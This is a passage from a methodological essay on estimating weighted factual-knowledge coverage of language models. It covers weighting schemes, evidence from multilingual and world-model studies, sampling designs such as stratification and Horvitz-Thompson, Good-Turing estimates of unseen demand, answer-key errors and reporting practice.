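Covariance is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both of their standard deviations, so the gap has three factors:

C − k̄ = ρ × (σ / w̄) × √(k̄(1 − k̄))

Here ρ is the correlation between weight and knowledge, and σ is the standard deviation of the weights, so σ / w̄ measures how uneven the weights are. The last factor is the standard deviation of k, which is at most 0.5 and is zero for a model that knows every fact or none.

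In the three-band example from the start, coverage was 21% by count and 88% by use. The unevenness is 60.4 and the last factor is 0.405. The correlation is only 0.0277, because the 1,000 head facts are a ten-thousandth of the inventory and nearly all the variation in what the model knows is among tail facts with the same tiny weight. The three factors still multiply to a gap of 68 points, so a researcher who found a correlation of 0.03 between a fact's popularity and a model's knowledge of it might wrongly conclude that popularity hardly matters.

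The same algebra works for any two weightings v and w, each scaled to add up to 1. Switching from v to w changes coverage by the covariance of w / v and k, with averages weighted by v. If v is a fact's share of use and w is its share of the stakes, w / v measures its stakes per use. Coverage falls if the facts the model lacks have higher stakes per use than the facts it knows, which is why the three-band model dropped from 88% by use to 57% by stakes.

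### Between equal and proportional weights

Weights don't have to be either equal or fully proportional to frequency. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put both options on one scale. They wanted to know how well tools such as machine translation serve speakers of the world's 6,500 or so languages. For each language, they divided a system's performance by the best possible performance to get its utility u, which ranges from 0 to 1. They then weighted each language by its number of speakers n, raised to the power τ:

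M(τ) = Σ n^τ u / Σ n^τ

All languages count equally when the weighting exponent τ is 0, and each counts in proportion to its number of speakers when τ is 1. A language with a billion speakers counts 1,000 times as much as one with a million at τ = 1, but only about 16 times as much at τ = 0.4.

The scores are now out of date, but they show how much τ matters. Most of the technologies that Blasi and colleagues examined scored far higher when languages were weighted by their number of speakers than when every language counted equally (τ = 0). The standard benchmarks for question answering covered only 17 languages, so even perfect answers in all of them would have scored about 0.3% at τ = 0. Speech synthesis covered more than 630 languages, but in most of them its quality was about half that of the best English system.

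The exponent also determines which languages developers should improve first. Suppose a language with a billion speakers has a utility of 0.9 and one with 20 million speakers has a utility of 0.1. Perfecting a language adds n^τ × (1 − u) to the formula's numerator. At τ = 1 this is 100 million for the large language and 18 million for the small one, so the large one comes first even though it is already well served. At τ = 0.4 it is 398 and 749, and the order reverses. In Blasi and colleagues' ranking of real languages, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish had priority at high values of τ, languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba at middle values, and languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri, at low values.

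*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) is a public leaderboard built on this formula. It uses τ = 0.4 to identify the most under-served languages and to reward new systems and datasets that help them. They chose 0.4 because they say it better balances speakers and languages, but that reason would justify 0.3 or 0.5 just as well.

On GlobalBench, systems for finding names of people and places in text scored 0.449 when languages were weighted by number of speakers and 0.007 when all languages counted equally. The gap came almost entirely from which languages had data. GlobalBench gives a language zero if it has no data for it, and it had data for only 60 of 6,671 languages. Those 60 are the first languages of 59% of people. Dividing each score by the share of speakers or languages covered gives an average utility of about 0.76 per speaker and 0.75 per language, so quality among the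 60 languages hardly depended on the number of speakers. The same rule explains why Portuguese was among the most under-served languages. Its ranking reflected a shortage of Portuguese results on the leaderboard rather than bad technology.

To apply the formula to facts, replace the number of speakers with how often people ask for or use each fact.

Ecologists use a similar exponent when they measure the diversity of species. In 1973 Mark Hill proposed a family of measures, now called Hill numbers, in which p is each species' share of all the individuals and the order q controls how much rare species count:

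D(q) = (Σ p^q)^(1 / (1 − q))

At q = 0 the formula gives the number of species. At q = 1 it is undefined, so ecologists use the value it approaches as q nears 1. A wood with 91 oaks and one tree from each of nine other species has 10 species at q = 0, but the equivalent of 1.6 equally common species at q = 1 and 1.2 at q = 2.

Hill numbers measure how concentrated a distribution is, whereas M(τ) measures how much of it a model covers. Weighted by use, the 10.1 million facts in the three-band example are equivalent to about 24,500 equally popular facts at order 1 and 2,800 at order 2. Reporting these numbers with the coverage score helps readers see that 88% coverage by use does not mean the model knows most of the inventory. Ecologists often plot diversity against the order q instead of defending a single value, and a tester could likewise plot coverage against τ.

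### One model, four exponents

Suppose a model knows only the million most popular facts in an inventory of 100 million. Its item-count coverage is 1%. Suppose also that demand follows a power law with exponent 1, so the r-th most popular fact has a weight of 1 / r. The weights of the top n facts then add up to about ln n + 0.577, which is 14.4 for the top million and 19.0 for all 100 million. The model's coverage by use is therefore 14.4 / 19.0, or 76%.

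Suppose another inventory has a million facts and a model knows all but the top 1,000. The table gives both models' coverage for several exponents, where an exponent of 0 means equal weights.

| Power-law exponent s | Knows only the top million of 100 million facts | Knows all but the top 1,000 of a million facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 76% | 48% |
| 1.2 | 97% | 18% |

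Small differences in the exponent change the score a lot. If two testers both weighted facts by demand, but one estimated the exponent of demand as 0.8 and the other as 1.2, the first would report 38% and the second 97% for the same model.

Wikipedia traffic provides some evidence for an exponent near 1. In data from Piccardi and colleagues, the most visited 7% of articles received 84% of the traffic. A power law would give these articles 57% of the traffic at an exponent of 0.8, 84% at 1.0 and 97% at 1.2. However, this comparison uses only one point on the curve, and demand for single facts may be more or less concentrated than demand for whole articles.

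Changing τ has the same effect as changing the exponent s, because raising 1 / r^s to the power τ gives 1 / r^(sτ). If demand has an exponent of 1, the model that knows the top million facts covers 76% at τ = 1, 38% at τ = 0.8 and 6% at GlobalBench's 0.4. A compromise value of τ can therefore give results much closer to those of equal weights than you might expect.

Most known gaps in language models resemble the first case, in which the tail is missing. The best models answer nearly all the questions in the easier tiers of Li's probes but only about a quarter of those in the hardest. Gaps at the head are rarer, but they can appear when popular facts change after training. Databases can have a much larger gap at the head if the weights reflect need, because a database of named facts can grow indefinitely without recording basic facts such as that people can't walk through walls.

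### Ordinary trips and detours

Weights also matter when the test items are situations instead of facts. A test made from ordinary use gives most of its weight to ordinary situations, and a model can do almost perfectly on these while failing on unusual ones.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on taxi trips in Manhattan. Each trip was a list of turns between a starting point and a destination on a street map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from routes that wandered at random. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid.

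The researchers then forced the models off their routes by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. These are the shares of valid trips:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

After a detour, a taxi is often somewhere that no sensible route to its destination would pass through. Such positions had almost no weight in the original test, so failures there hardly affected the score. The model trained on random routes had seen many more of these positions and was far more robust to detours.

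An invented game shows how extreme this can be. Players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. Because a column is rarely full, a program that picks one at random, with no information about the state of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions and so scores nearly 100%.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-route model's trips and found impossible streets, including some that would have to pass over others. They concluded that none of the models had recovered the real map.

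Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later overturned part of this conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the random-route model's internal activity that the taxi was there. When they altered this activity to "move" the taxi to another intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new position. The model represented the street map well but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. In the model trained on shortest routes, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy.

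The random-route model most often lost track of its position late in a long trip, when its destination was still far away. These situations made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary trips but 5.4% in a test with more distant destinations, so the harder test gave them 54 times as much weight. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's internal signal of its position, its success rate with deliberately unhelpful detours rose from 63% to 72%.

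More training also helped. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models on the same random routes six times instead of once. With 75% of turns replaced, 85% of trips were valid. Two other training methods that make a model predict further ahead raised this to 95%.

A harder test can also change the task, and no reweighting of the old test would capture that. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they briefly trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. All of these models are small and learned from one kind of data, so they are weak evidence about general-purpose language models. But they show that a model can score near 100% because the test rarely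 includes the situations where it fails.

### Whose needs set the weights

Weighting facts by how much people ask for them or rely on them requires deciding which people count. A measure can count each person equally, each country equally, or only the people who use the model.

In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) gave every country equal weight. They asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and access to electricity, for about 200 countries. They measured error as the difference between the model's figure and the true one, divided by the larger of the two. The average error was 0.316 for North America and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. All 20 models showed such disparities, and the 15 countries with the lowest errors all had high incomes.

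Weighting countries equally gives people in less populous countries much more weight than people in more populous ones. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, so each person in Tuvalu gets over 100,000 times as much weight as each person in India. The invented example below compares the options for three countries.

| Country | People | Users of the model | Economic output | Local facts the model knows |
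|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 300 million | 200 million | $25 trillion | 90% |
| Populous | 1.4 billion | 200 million | $4 trillion | 70% |
| Small and poor | 10 million | 1 million | $10 billion | 40% |

The model's coverage is 67% if every country counts equally, 73% if countries are weighted by population, 80% if they are weighted by number of users, and 87% if they are weighted by economic output.

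Research has often concentrated where there is more money, although few people would defend counting a fact more because it concerns rich people. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output associated with a language's users predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of users did. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) calculates an economic footprint for each language by multiplying each country's output by the share of its people who speak the language and adding up the results, then compares the footprint with models' scores. *TiEBe* (2025), a test with more than 23,000 questions about events in 23 regions, reports that models recall events in richer regions better. By the covariance rule, weighting those regions by economic output would therefore give a higher score than counting them equally.

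A test can also favour one part of the world because more of its questions are about that part. In *ListQA* (2026), where models are asked to list facts, North America accounts for 78% of the items. Models did worst on Africa and Asia, but these continents hardly affect the overall score. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) avoids this problem by using 600 claims spread evenly over six regions. All the models it covered checked claims from the Global North more accurately.

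The most detailed recent evidence comes from Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*. They collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly from school, university and professional exams. They distinguished facts that are the same everywhere, such as physical laws, from rules that vary by country, such as speed limits. They also separated widely documented facts about a place from those found mainly in local sources, such as facts about traditional instruments or dishes. These are some of the results when models answered in the original language, with each language counted equally:

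| Model | Same everywhere | Varies by country | Widely documented | Mainly in local sources | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 67.3% |

The four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested were on average 14.5 points less accurate on facts from local sources than on widely documented ones. None is from the newest generation, so the gap may have narrowed. The categories are imperfect because GPT-5.5 assigned them, and its labels matched those of human annotators on only 76% of a sample. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, so the scores overstate what the models know.

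Models do better on tests that translate the same questions into many languages. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* gives a top average of 93 across its languages and a top score of 95 for English, though the ranking is undated and newer models have since overtaken those in it. With a gap that small, weighting languages by their number of speakers instead of equally would hardly change the result. But the ranking includes questions translated from an American test, so it mostly measures whether a model can use the same knowledge in another language. It doesn't show whether the model knows what people learn where that language is spoken.

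Covering more languages can make each language's score less precise. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) gives up to 200 languages equal weight in its average and reports poor results for Swahili despite its many speakers. However, each score for a given model, task and language came from only ten questions.

Counting people equally is the easiest choice to defend for a measure meant to reflect humanity's needs. Its main drawback is that a model could know nothing about dozens of small countries and still score almost as well. Counting countries equally prevents this, and suits a measure of how much of each society's knowledge a model has captured. But the result then depends on borders. When the Soviet Union split into 15 countries, the combined weight of its former citizens would have risen 15-fold, with no change in what they needed to know.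 Results by language similarly depend on how languages are divided. Blasi and colleagues found that question answering worked about 10% less well for coastal Swahili speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya, a difference that a single score for Swahili would hide.

Weighting facts by how many users ask about them is the best way to predict how well a product serves its current customers, but it is a poor guide to what other people need.

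Using any of these weights on facts about countries is also a problem because people often need facts about places where they don't live, and many of the facts they need aren't about countries at all. A farmer in Malawi may find it more useful to know about plant diseases than about Malawi's carbon emissions, one of WorldBench's 11 statistics. Questions from local exams are probably closer to what people use, but they still reflect what a school or licensing authority thinks people should know.

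### Rankings that survive a change of weights

Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better may not need exact weights. It is often enough to agree that more frequent facts should count at least as much as less frequent ones.

Model A scores at least as high as model B under every weighting that favours frequent facts if and only if, for every r, A knows at least as many of the r most frequent facts as B does.

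To see why, let w(r) be the weight of the r-th fact, with w(r + 1) = 0 after the last one. The difference between the total weights of the facts the two models know is

Σ (w(r) − w(r + 1)) × (A(r) − B(r))

The first bracket is never negative, because the weights never increase down the ranking. If the second bracket is never negative either, A scores at least as high as B. If instead B knows more of the top r facts for some r, then a weighting that counts those r facts equally and ignores the rest gives B the higher score.

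Here is an example with five facts and three models, where fact 1 is the most frequent:

| Model | Facts it knows | Known in top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2, 3, 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A does at least as well as B under every weighting that favours frequent facts. Whether A or C scores higher depends on the weights. C wins by four facts to three if all facts count equally, but if the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, A wins by 1.75 to 1.28.

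The test's main advantage is that it needs only the order of the facts. Testers who disagree about whether demand has an exponent of 0.8 or 1.2 can still agree on the winner. Its main drawback is that it is very strict. If one model knows more facts overall but only the other knows the most popular fact, neither can win under every weighting.

When neither of two models leads in every group of facts, the tester can calculate how uneven the weights must be to change their order. Suppose one model knows 95 of the top 100 facts and 300 of the next 900, while another knows 90 and 400. If facts within each group count equally, the first model is ahead only when a top fact counts more than 20 times as much as one of the others. Many people could say whether the ratio should be above or below 20, even if they couldn't name an exact one.

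A simpler version of the test works for groups with no natural order, because a model that is ahead in every group is ahead overall whatever the weights. In the *INCLUDE-2.0* results above, Gemini 3.5 Flash beats GPT-5.5 on all four types of question, so changing the weights of the types can't reverse their order. When the same questions were in English, GPT-5.5 was ahead on all four, but by only 0.1 points on facts from local sources. Which model is better therefore depends on the language of the questions, not on how the types are weighted.

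Ordering facts by frequency doesn't help when they are weighted by stakes, because high-stakes facts may be rare. The tester can repeat the test with the facts ordered by stakes. A model that wins both tests also wins under any blend of the two weightings, because its leads under the two weightings add together.

The test assumes that each fact's value is independent of the others, which is false for pairs like the patient's allergy and the tablet's ingredient. It also covers only changes in the weights of the items tested, so it could not have shown Kucia and Gawlik that hybrid search would lose its lead on questions in students' own words.

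## Estimating weighted coverage from a limited test

The calculations so far assume that we know exactly which facts a model knows. Nobody can ask ten million questions and check the answers, so every coverage figure is an estimate from a sample.

The sample can be small, because its precision depends on the number of questions and hardly at all on the size of the inventory. If a tester draws n facts at random and the model knows a share p of them, the 95% interval for item-count coverage is roughly

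p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of 3.1 points, whether the inventory has a hundred thousand facts or a hundred million. But when facts have very different weights, the same 1,000 questions can be almost useless for estimating weighted coverage.

### Giving every fact the same chance

Suppose an inventory has a million facts and the r-th most used fact has a weight of 1/r. The top 1,000 facts carry 52% of the weight, but a uniform sample of 1,000 questions contains only one of them on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. A model that knows every fact except the top 1,000 has a true coverage of 48%, but it would score 100% on those samples.

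The effective sample size measures how much precision is lost to uneven weights:

n(eff) = (Σw)² / Σw²

The sums run over the questions in the sample. The result is the number of equally weighted questions that would give about the same precision, if the model is no more likely to know heavily weighted facts than others. It equals the actual number of questions when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one question has nearly all the weight.

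If the uniform sample contained evenly spaced facts, ranked 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to a million, its effective size would be about 34. At a coverage of 80%, the margin of error would be 13 points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 equally weighted questions. If the sample contained the 100th most used fact instead of the 1,000th, its effective size would drop below 3, and that one question would account for 61% of the score.

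Even 34 is too optimistic because the formula uses only the weights of the sampled facts and leaves out the 999 top facts that the sample missed.

### Drawing facts by weight

The tester can instead draw facts with probability proportional to their weight. The unweighted share of correct answers is then an estimate of weighted coverage. In the million-fact inventory, the most used fact would come up about 69 times in 1,000 draws, but the tester can ask about it once and count the answer 69 times. The 1,000 draws would contain about 690 different facts.

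Such a sample measures knowledge of rare facts as poorly as a uniform sample measures knowledge of common ones. On average, only seven of the 1,000 draws come from the rarest 100,000 facts, a tenth of the inventory. Seven questions are too few to reliably distinguish a model that knows 20% of those facts from one that knows 50%. The tester could still estimate item-count coverage by giving the rarer facts in the sample more weight, but this would reduce the effective sample size to about 139.

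### Dividing by the chance of selection

The correction that makes this possible is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Let π(i) be the probability that fact i gets into the sample, and W the total weight of the inventory. The estimate of coverage is

Ĉ = (1 / W) × Σ w(i)k(i) / π(i)

where the sum runs over the facts in the sample. A fact that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts ten times, because it stands for itself and nine others that the sample left out. The estimate is right on average because each fact contributes w(i)k(i) / π(i) with probability π(i), which averages out to w(i)k(i).

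In a uniform sample, every fact has the same chance of selection, π(i), and the weights stay in the formula. If the chance of selection is proportional to weight, the two cancel and the estimate is the share of correct answers. (If a fact can be drawn more than once, the tester divides by its expected number of draws instead.) The tester can therefore use one set of answers to estimate coverage under any weighting, as long as every fact with nonzero weight had a chance of being selected.

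An estimator that is right on average can still be far off on a single sample. Suppose a uniform sample of 1,000 happens to include the most used of the million facts, and the model knows it. That fact had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, so it counts 1,000 times and by itself adds about 6,900 percentage points to the estimate. Testers usually avoid such results by dividing by the sum of w(i) / π(i) over the sample instead of by W. This keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% but introduces a slight bias, and it adds no information about head facts missing from the sample.

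### Sampling within frequency bands

A better solution is to divide the inventory into bands by frequency and draw a separate random sample from each. If the model knows a share p(b) of the sampled facts in band b, and the band carries a share W(b) of the total weight, then

Ĉ = Σ W(b) × p(b)

To change the weighting, the tester only has to change W(b).

The table below compares the three designs on the three-band inventory introduced at the start, with 1,200 questions per design. The model knows 99% of the head, 90% of the torso and 20% of the tail. The last three columns give the 95% margins, in percentage points, after combining the bands by their known weights.

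| Design | Head questions | Torso questions | Tail questions | Coverage by count | Coverage by use | Coverage by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact equally likely | 0.1 | 12 | 1,188 | ±2.3 | No usable estimate | No usable estimate |
| In proportion to use | 720 | 360 | 120 | ±7.1 | ±1.3 | ±3.7 |
| Same number from each band | 400 | 400 | 400 | ±3.9 | ±1.1 | ±2.2 |

Nearly nine in ten uniform samples would include no head questions. The head accounts for 60% of use, so even a tester who knew the coverage of the other bands exactly could say only that coverage by use is between 29% and 89%. Drawing the same number of questions from each band estimates coverage by count less precisely than a uniform sample does, but it gives useful estimates under all three weightings.

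The best split for a single weighting, known as Neyman allocation, gives each band questions in proportion to W(b) × √(p(b)(1 − p(b))). Bands get more questions when they carry more weight and when p(b) is closer to 0.5. For coverage by use, this would assign 378 questions to the head, 569 to the torso and 253 to the tail, but the margin would shrink only from 1.13 to 1.07 points. The best split also depends on the weighting and on results the tester doesn't have yet, so equal numbers are a sensible default.

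Bands help more when they better separate what a model gets right from what it gets wrong. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouping images by how likely the classifier was to be right. Grouping cut the number of labelled images needed for the same precision to about a tenth on one dataset, but didn't reduce it on another.

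A tester who sorts facts into bands by an unreliable measure of popularity loses some precision but does not bias the result. Similarly, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's answers by the model's stated confidence, and explains that the estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because answers are sampled randomly within each group and the groups are weighted by size. If weights vary a lot within a band, the tester also has to account for them there. With weights of 1 / r, the first fact in a head of 1,000 has 1,000 times the weight of the last, so it is best to ask about every fact in the head or to sample them in proportion to weight.

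### Using predictions to need fewer questions

A tester can often roughly predict which facts a model knows, for example from the facts' popularity or from other models' answers. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) describes how to use such predictions without assuming they are accurate. The tester averages the predictions over the whole inventory, then corrects this average using the prediction error in a random sample.

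Suppose the predicted share of tail facts that the model knows is 25%. For the tail facts in the sample, the predicted share is 24%, but the model actually knows 20%. The predictions were four points too high, so the estimate for the whole tail is 21%. This correction narrows the interval when the predictions are good but can widen it when they are bad, so Kawano and colleagues also use a version that relies less on the predictions when they are uninformative. Fogliato and colleagues found that this kind of correction added little once they had sampled within well-chosen groups.

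If a tester splits 1,200 questions into three bands and 40 subjects, each of the 120 groups gets ten questions, too few for a reliable score. Kawano and colleagues move each group's score toward the value a statistical model predicts from all the groups. The group's own result gets a weight of σ² / (σ² + d), where d is the sampling variance of that result and σ² is the variance of the groups' true scores around the prediction. A group with few questions has a large d, so most of its estimate comes from the other groups. This usually makes the scores more accurate, but it can hide a subject that is an exception, so the raw results belong in the report as well.

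### Tests that nobody drew at random

All of these methods require the tester to know how likely each fact was to be selected. Most benchmarks don't meet this condition, because their creators chose questions that seemed interesting or that models had answered incorrectly.

Kawano and colleagues show what happens when a tester treats a biased sample as random. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated every response from a language model, so the true average rating was known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. The estimated averages were too low, and larger samples did not correct them. As the samples grew, the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

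A benchmark of 4,000 hard questions may therefore be less informative about a model's coverage than 400 random ones. It can still be good for comparing models, although Kawano and colleagues cite evidence that random subsets of a benchmark are also competitive for this when two models perform similarly.

### Demand that a log has not yet shown

When the weights come from a log of requests, the log is only a sample. Even a long log won't contain every fact that people will later ask for. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate the share of future requests that will be for facts missing from the log, which Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of requests in it. If 45,000 of 100,000 requests are for facts requested only once, about 45% of the next requests will be for facts that are not in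 the log.

This works because a request picked at random from the log has a 45% chance of being the only one for its fact, which means it would have been new to the rest of the log. If the next request is like a random past one, it has about the same chance of being new.

The method assumes that requests are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. Under those conditions it is very accurate. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) cites proofs that its bias is at most 2 / (n + 1) for n requests and that its error shrinks roughly as 1 / √n, to about 0.3 percentage points for 100,000 requests.

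Real logs often break these assumptions. A news event makes many people ask for the same fact within a few hours, which leaves fewer facts with a single request and makes the estimate too low. One person who asks thousands of unusual questions makes the estimate too high. Razniewski and colleagues describe the same problem with paid workers who list items for a database, where a single "streaker" can add a long list at once. One remedy is to cap each worker's new items at two standard deviations above the average. The estimate is also too high if the software counts two wordings of the same question as requests for different facts.

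*Forking* (2026) applied the method to text to predict how often a familiar phrase would continue in a way that had not appeared before. The estimates closely followed how this rate changed with the phrase's frequency but were too low overall. Anyone with a request log can check for similar errors by using the first half to predict how many requests in the second half will be new.

A test can estimate coverage accurately despite a large unseen share if its questions are a random sample of requests. Facts requested once represent those that nobody has requested yet, so dropping them as noise biases the estimate. Suppose 45% of requests are for once-requested facts, and a model answers 60% of these and 90% of the rest. A random sample of all requests would give a coverage of 76.5%, the right figure for future demand. Dropping the once-requested facts would raise the estimate to 90%.

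The same reasoning corrects the weights of single facts. Raw counts assign all the demand to facts in the log, so on average they overstate demand for the rare ones. If 45,000 facts have one request and 10,000 have two, each fact in the first group should count as 2 × 10,000 / 45,000, or 0.44 requests. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) points out, the raw count is more accurate for facts with many requests, so in practice people apply the correction only below a threshold.

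Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a related method to estimate how many facts a model knows but has not yet stated. They asked several older models to name 20 mathematical theorems, repeated the request up to 30,000 times, and estimated how many more valid theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189, which put GPT-4o ahead.

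These totals are much less reliable than an estimate of unseen demand, because a million unseen facts that hardly ever come up would add a million to the total while barely changing the share of demand. Some of the results are also impossible. The estimate for Mistral 7B is 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds.

### Wrong answers in the key

A test also needs correct reference answers, and these are hardest to get for obscure facts. In the Incompressible Knowledge Probes, which Li audited in detail, an automated check flagged 89 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. Of these, 59 were about people who share a name with a researcher at another institution.

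In an earlier audit of the 557 questions drawn from Wikidata, Li rewrote 64, replaced 51 and corrected the answers to four. Some of the errors came from Wikidata, which credited a Giacometti sculpture to the foundry that cast it and had the wrong founding year for a medical college. Wikidata's reliability varied greatly by type of fact. In small samples of obscure entities, web searches confirmed all the river mouths and about 95% of the founding years, but only a quarter of the company headquarters. The other headquarters were often out of date because the company had moved.

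A wrong answer key can also make a fact look more obscure than it is. Li reports that the questions with corrected answers moved from tier seven (questions no landmark model got right) to tier five, because models had already been answering them correctly.

Errors of this kind distort scores most when every fact counts equally, because nearly all the weight then falls on rare facts. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 0.1% of head facts, 1% of torso facts and 10% of tail facts in the three-band inventory. A model that knew every fact would score 90.1% by count, 94.7% by stakes and 98.6% by use. As models improve, errors in the key make up a larger share of their apparent gaps.

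The tester should check the answer key wherever the model's answer disagrees with it, and also check a random sample of the answers marked correct, because disagreements reveal only the key errors that lower the model's score. Removing doubtful questions excludes the facts they cover. Li left out researchers with two-character Chinese names because several people often share one, which gives zero weight to facts about many Chinese researchers. Adding a detail that identifies the right person, such as a university, keeps such facts in the test.

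### What a report should contain

Results for each band are the most useful to publish because readers can then apply their own weights. Suppose the model in the three-band example answers 400 questions per band, and its score in each band matches its true knowledge of that band.

| Band | Correct answers | Share known | 95% interval | Share of items | Share of use | Share of stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
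| Head | 396 of 400 | 99% | 97.5–99.6% | 0.01% | 60% | 20% |
| Torso | 360 of 400 | 90% | 86.7–92.6% | 0.99% | 30% | 30% |
| Tail | 80 of 400 | 20% | 16.4–24.2% | 99.0% | 10% | 50% |

The report should then give coverage under several weightings, each with its margin: 20.7% by count (±3.9 points), 88.4% by use (±1.1) and 56.8% by stakes (±2.2). A reader who would give the tail 30% of the weight can calculate their own figure from the table. With band results for two models, readers can also check whether one leads under every weighting that favours frequent facts. If both models answered the same questions, the tester should calculate the margin for the difference between them directly, since it is usually smaller than the margin found by combining their separate ones.

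The report should name the source of the weights and the period they cover, not just say "weighted by popularity", because measures of popularity often disagree. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared the number of links to an entity in a graph of facts with its mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and its page views in 2024. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 links in the graph but only one mention in the articles, and some entities with many page views had few links.

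The tester should also fix the weights, the bands and the rule for scoring refusals before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer could try several reasonable weightings and publish the one that gives the highest score. Changing the exponent can move a score from 38% to 76%, as it did for the model that knew only the top million facts. Publishing the weights before the test lets others confirm that nobody changed them afterwards.

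The margins cover only sampling error. They don't include errors in the answer key or uncertainty about the weights, which can be much larger. Printing only "56.8% ± 2.2" for coverage by stakes would make the result look far more certain than it is, so a report should also give the range of 45% to 69% that comes from doubling or halving the losses for tail facts.
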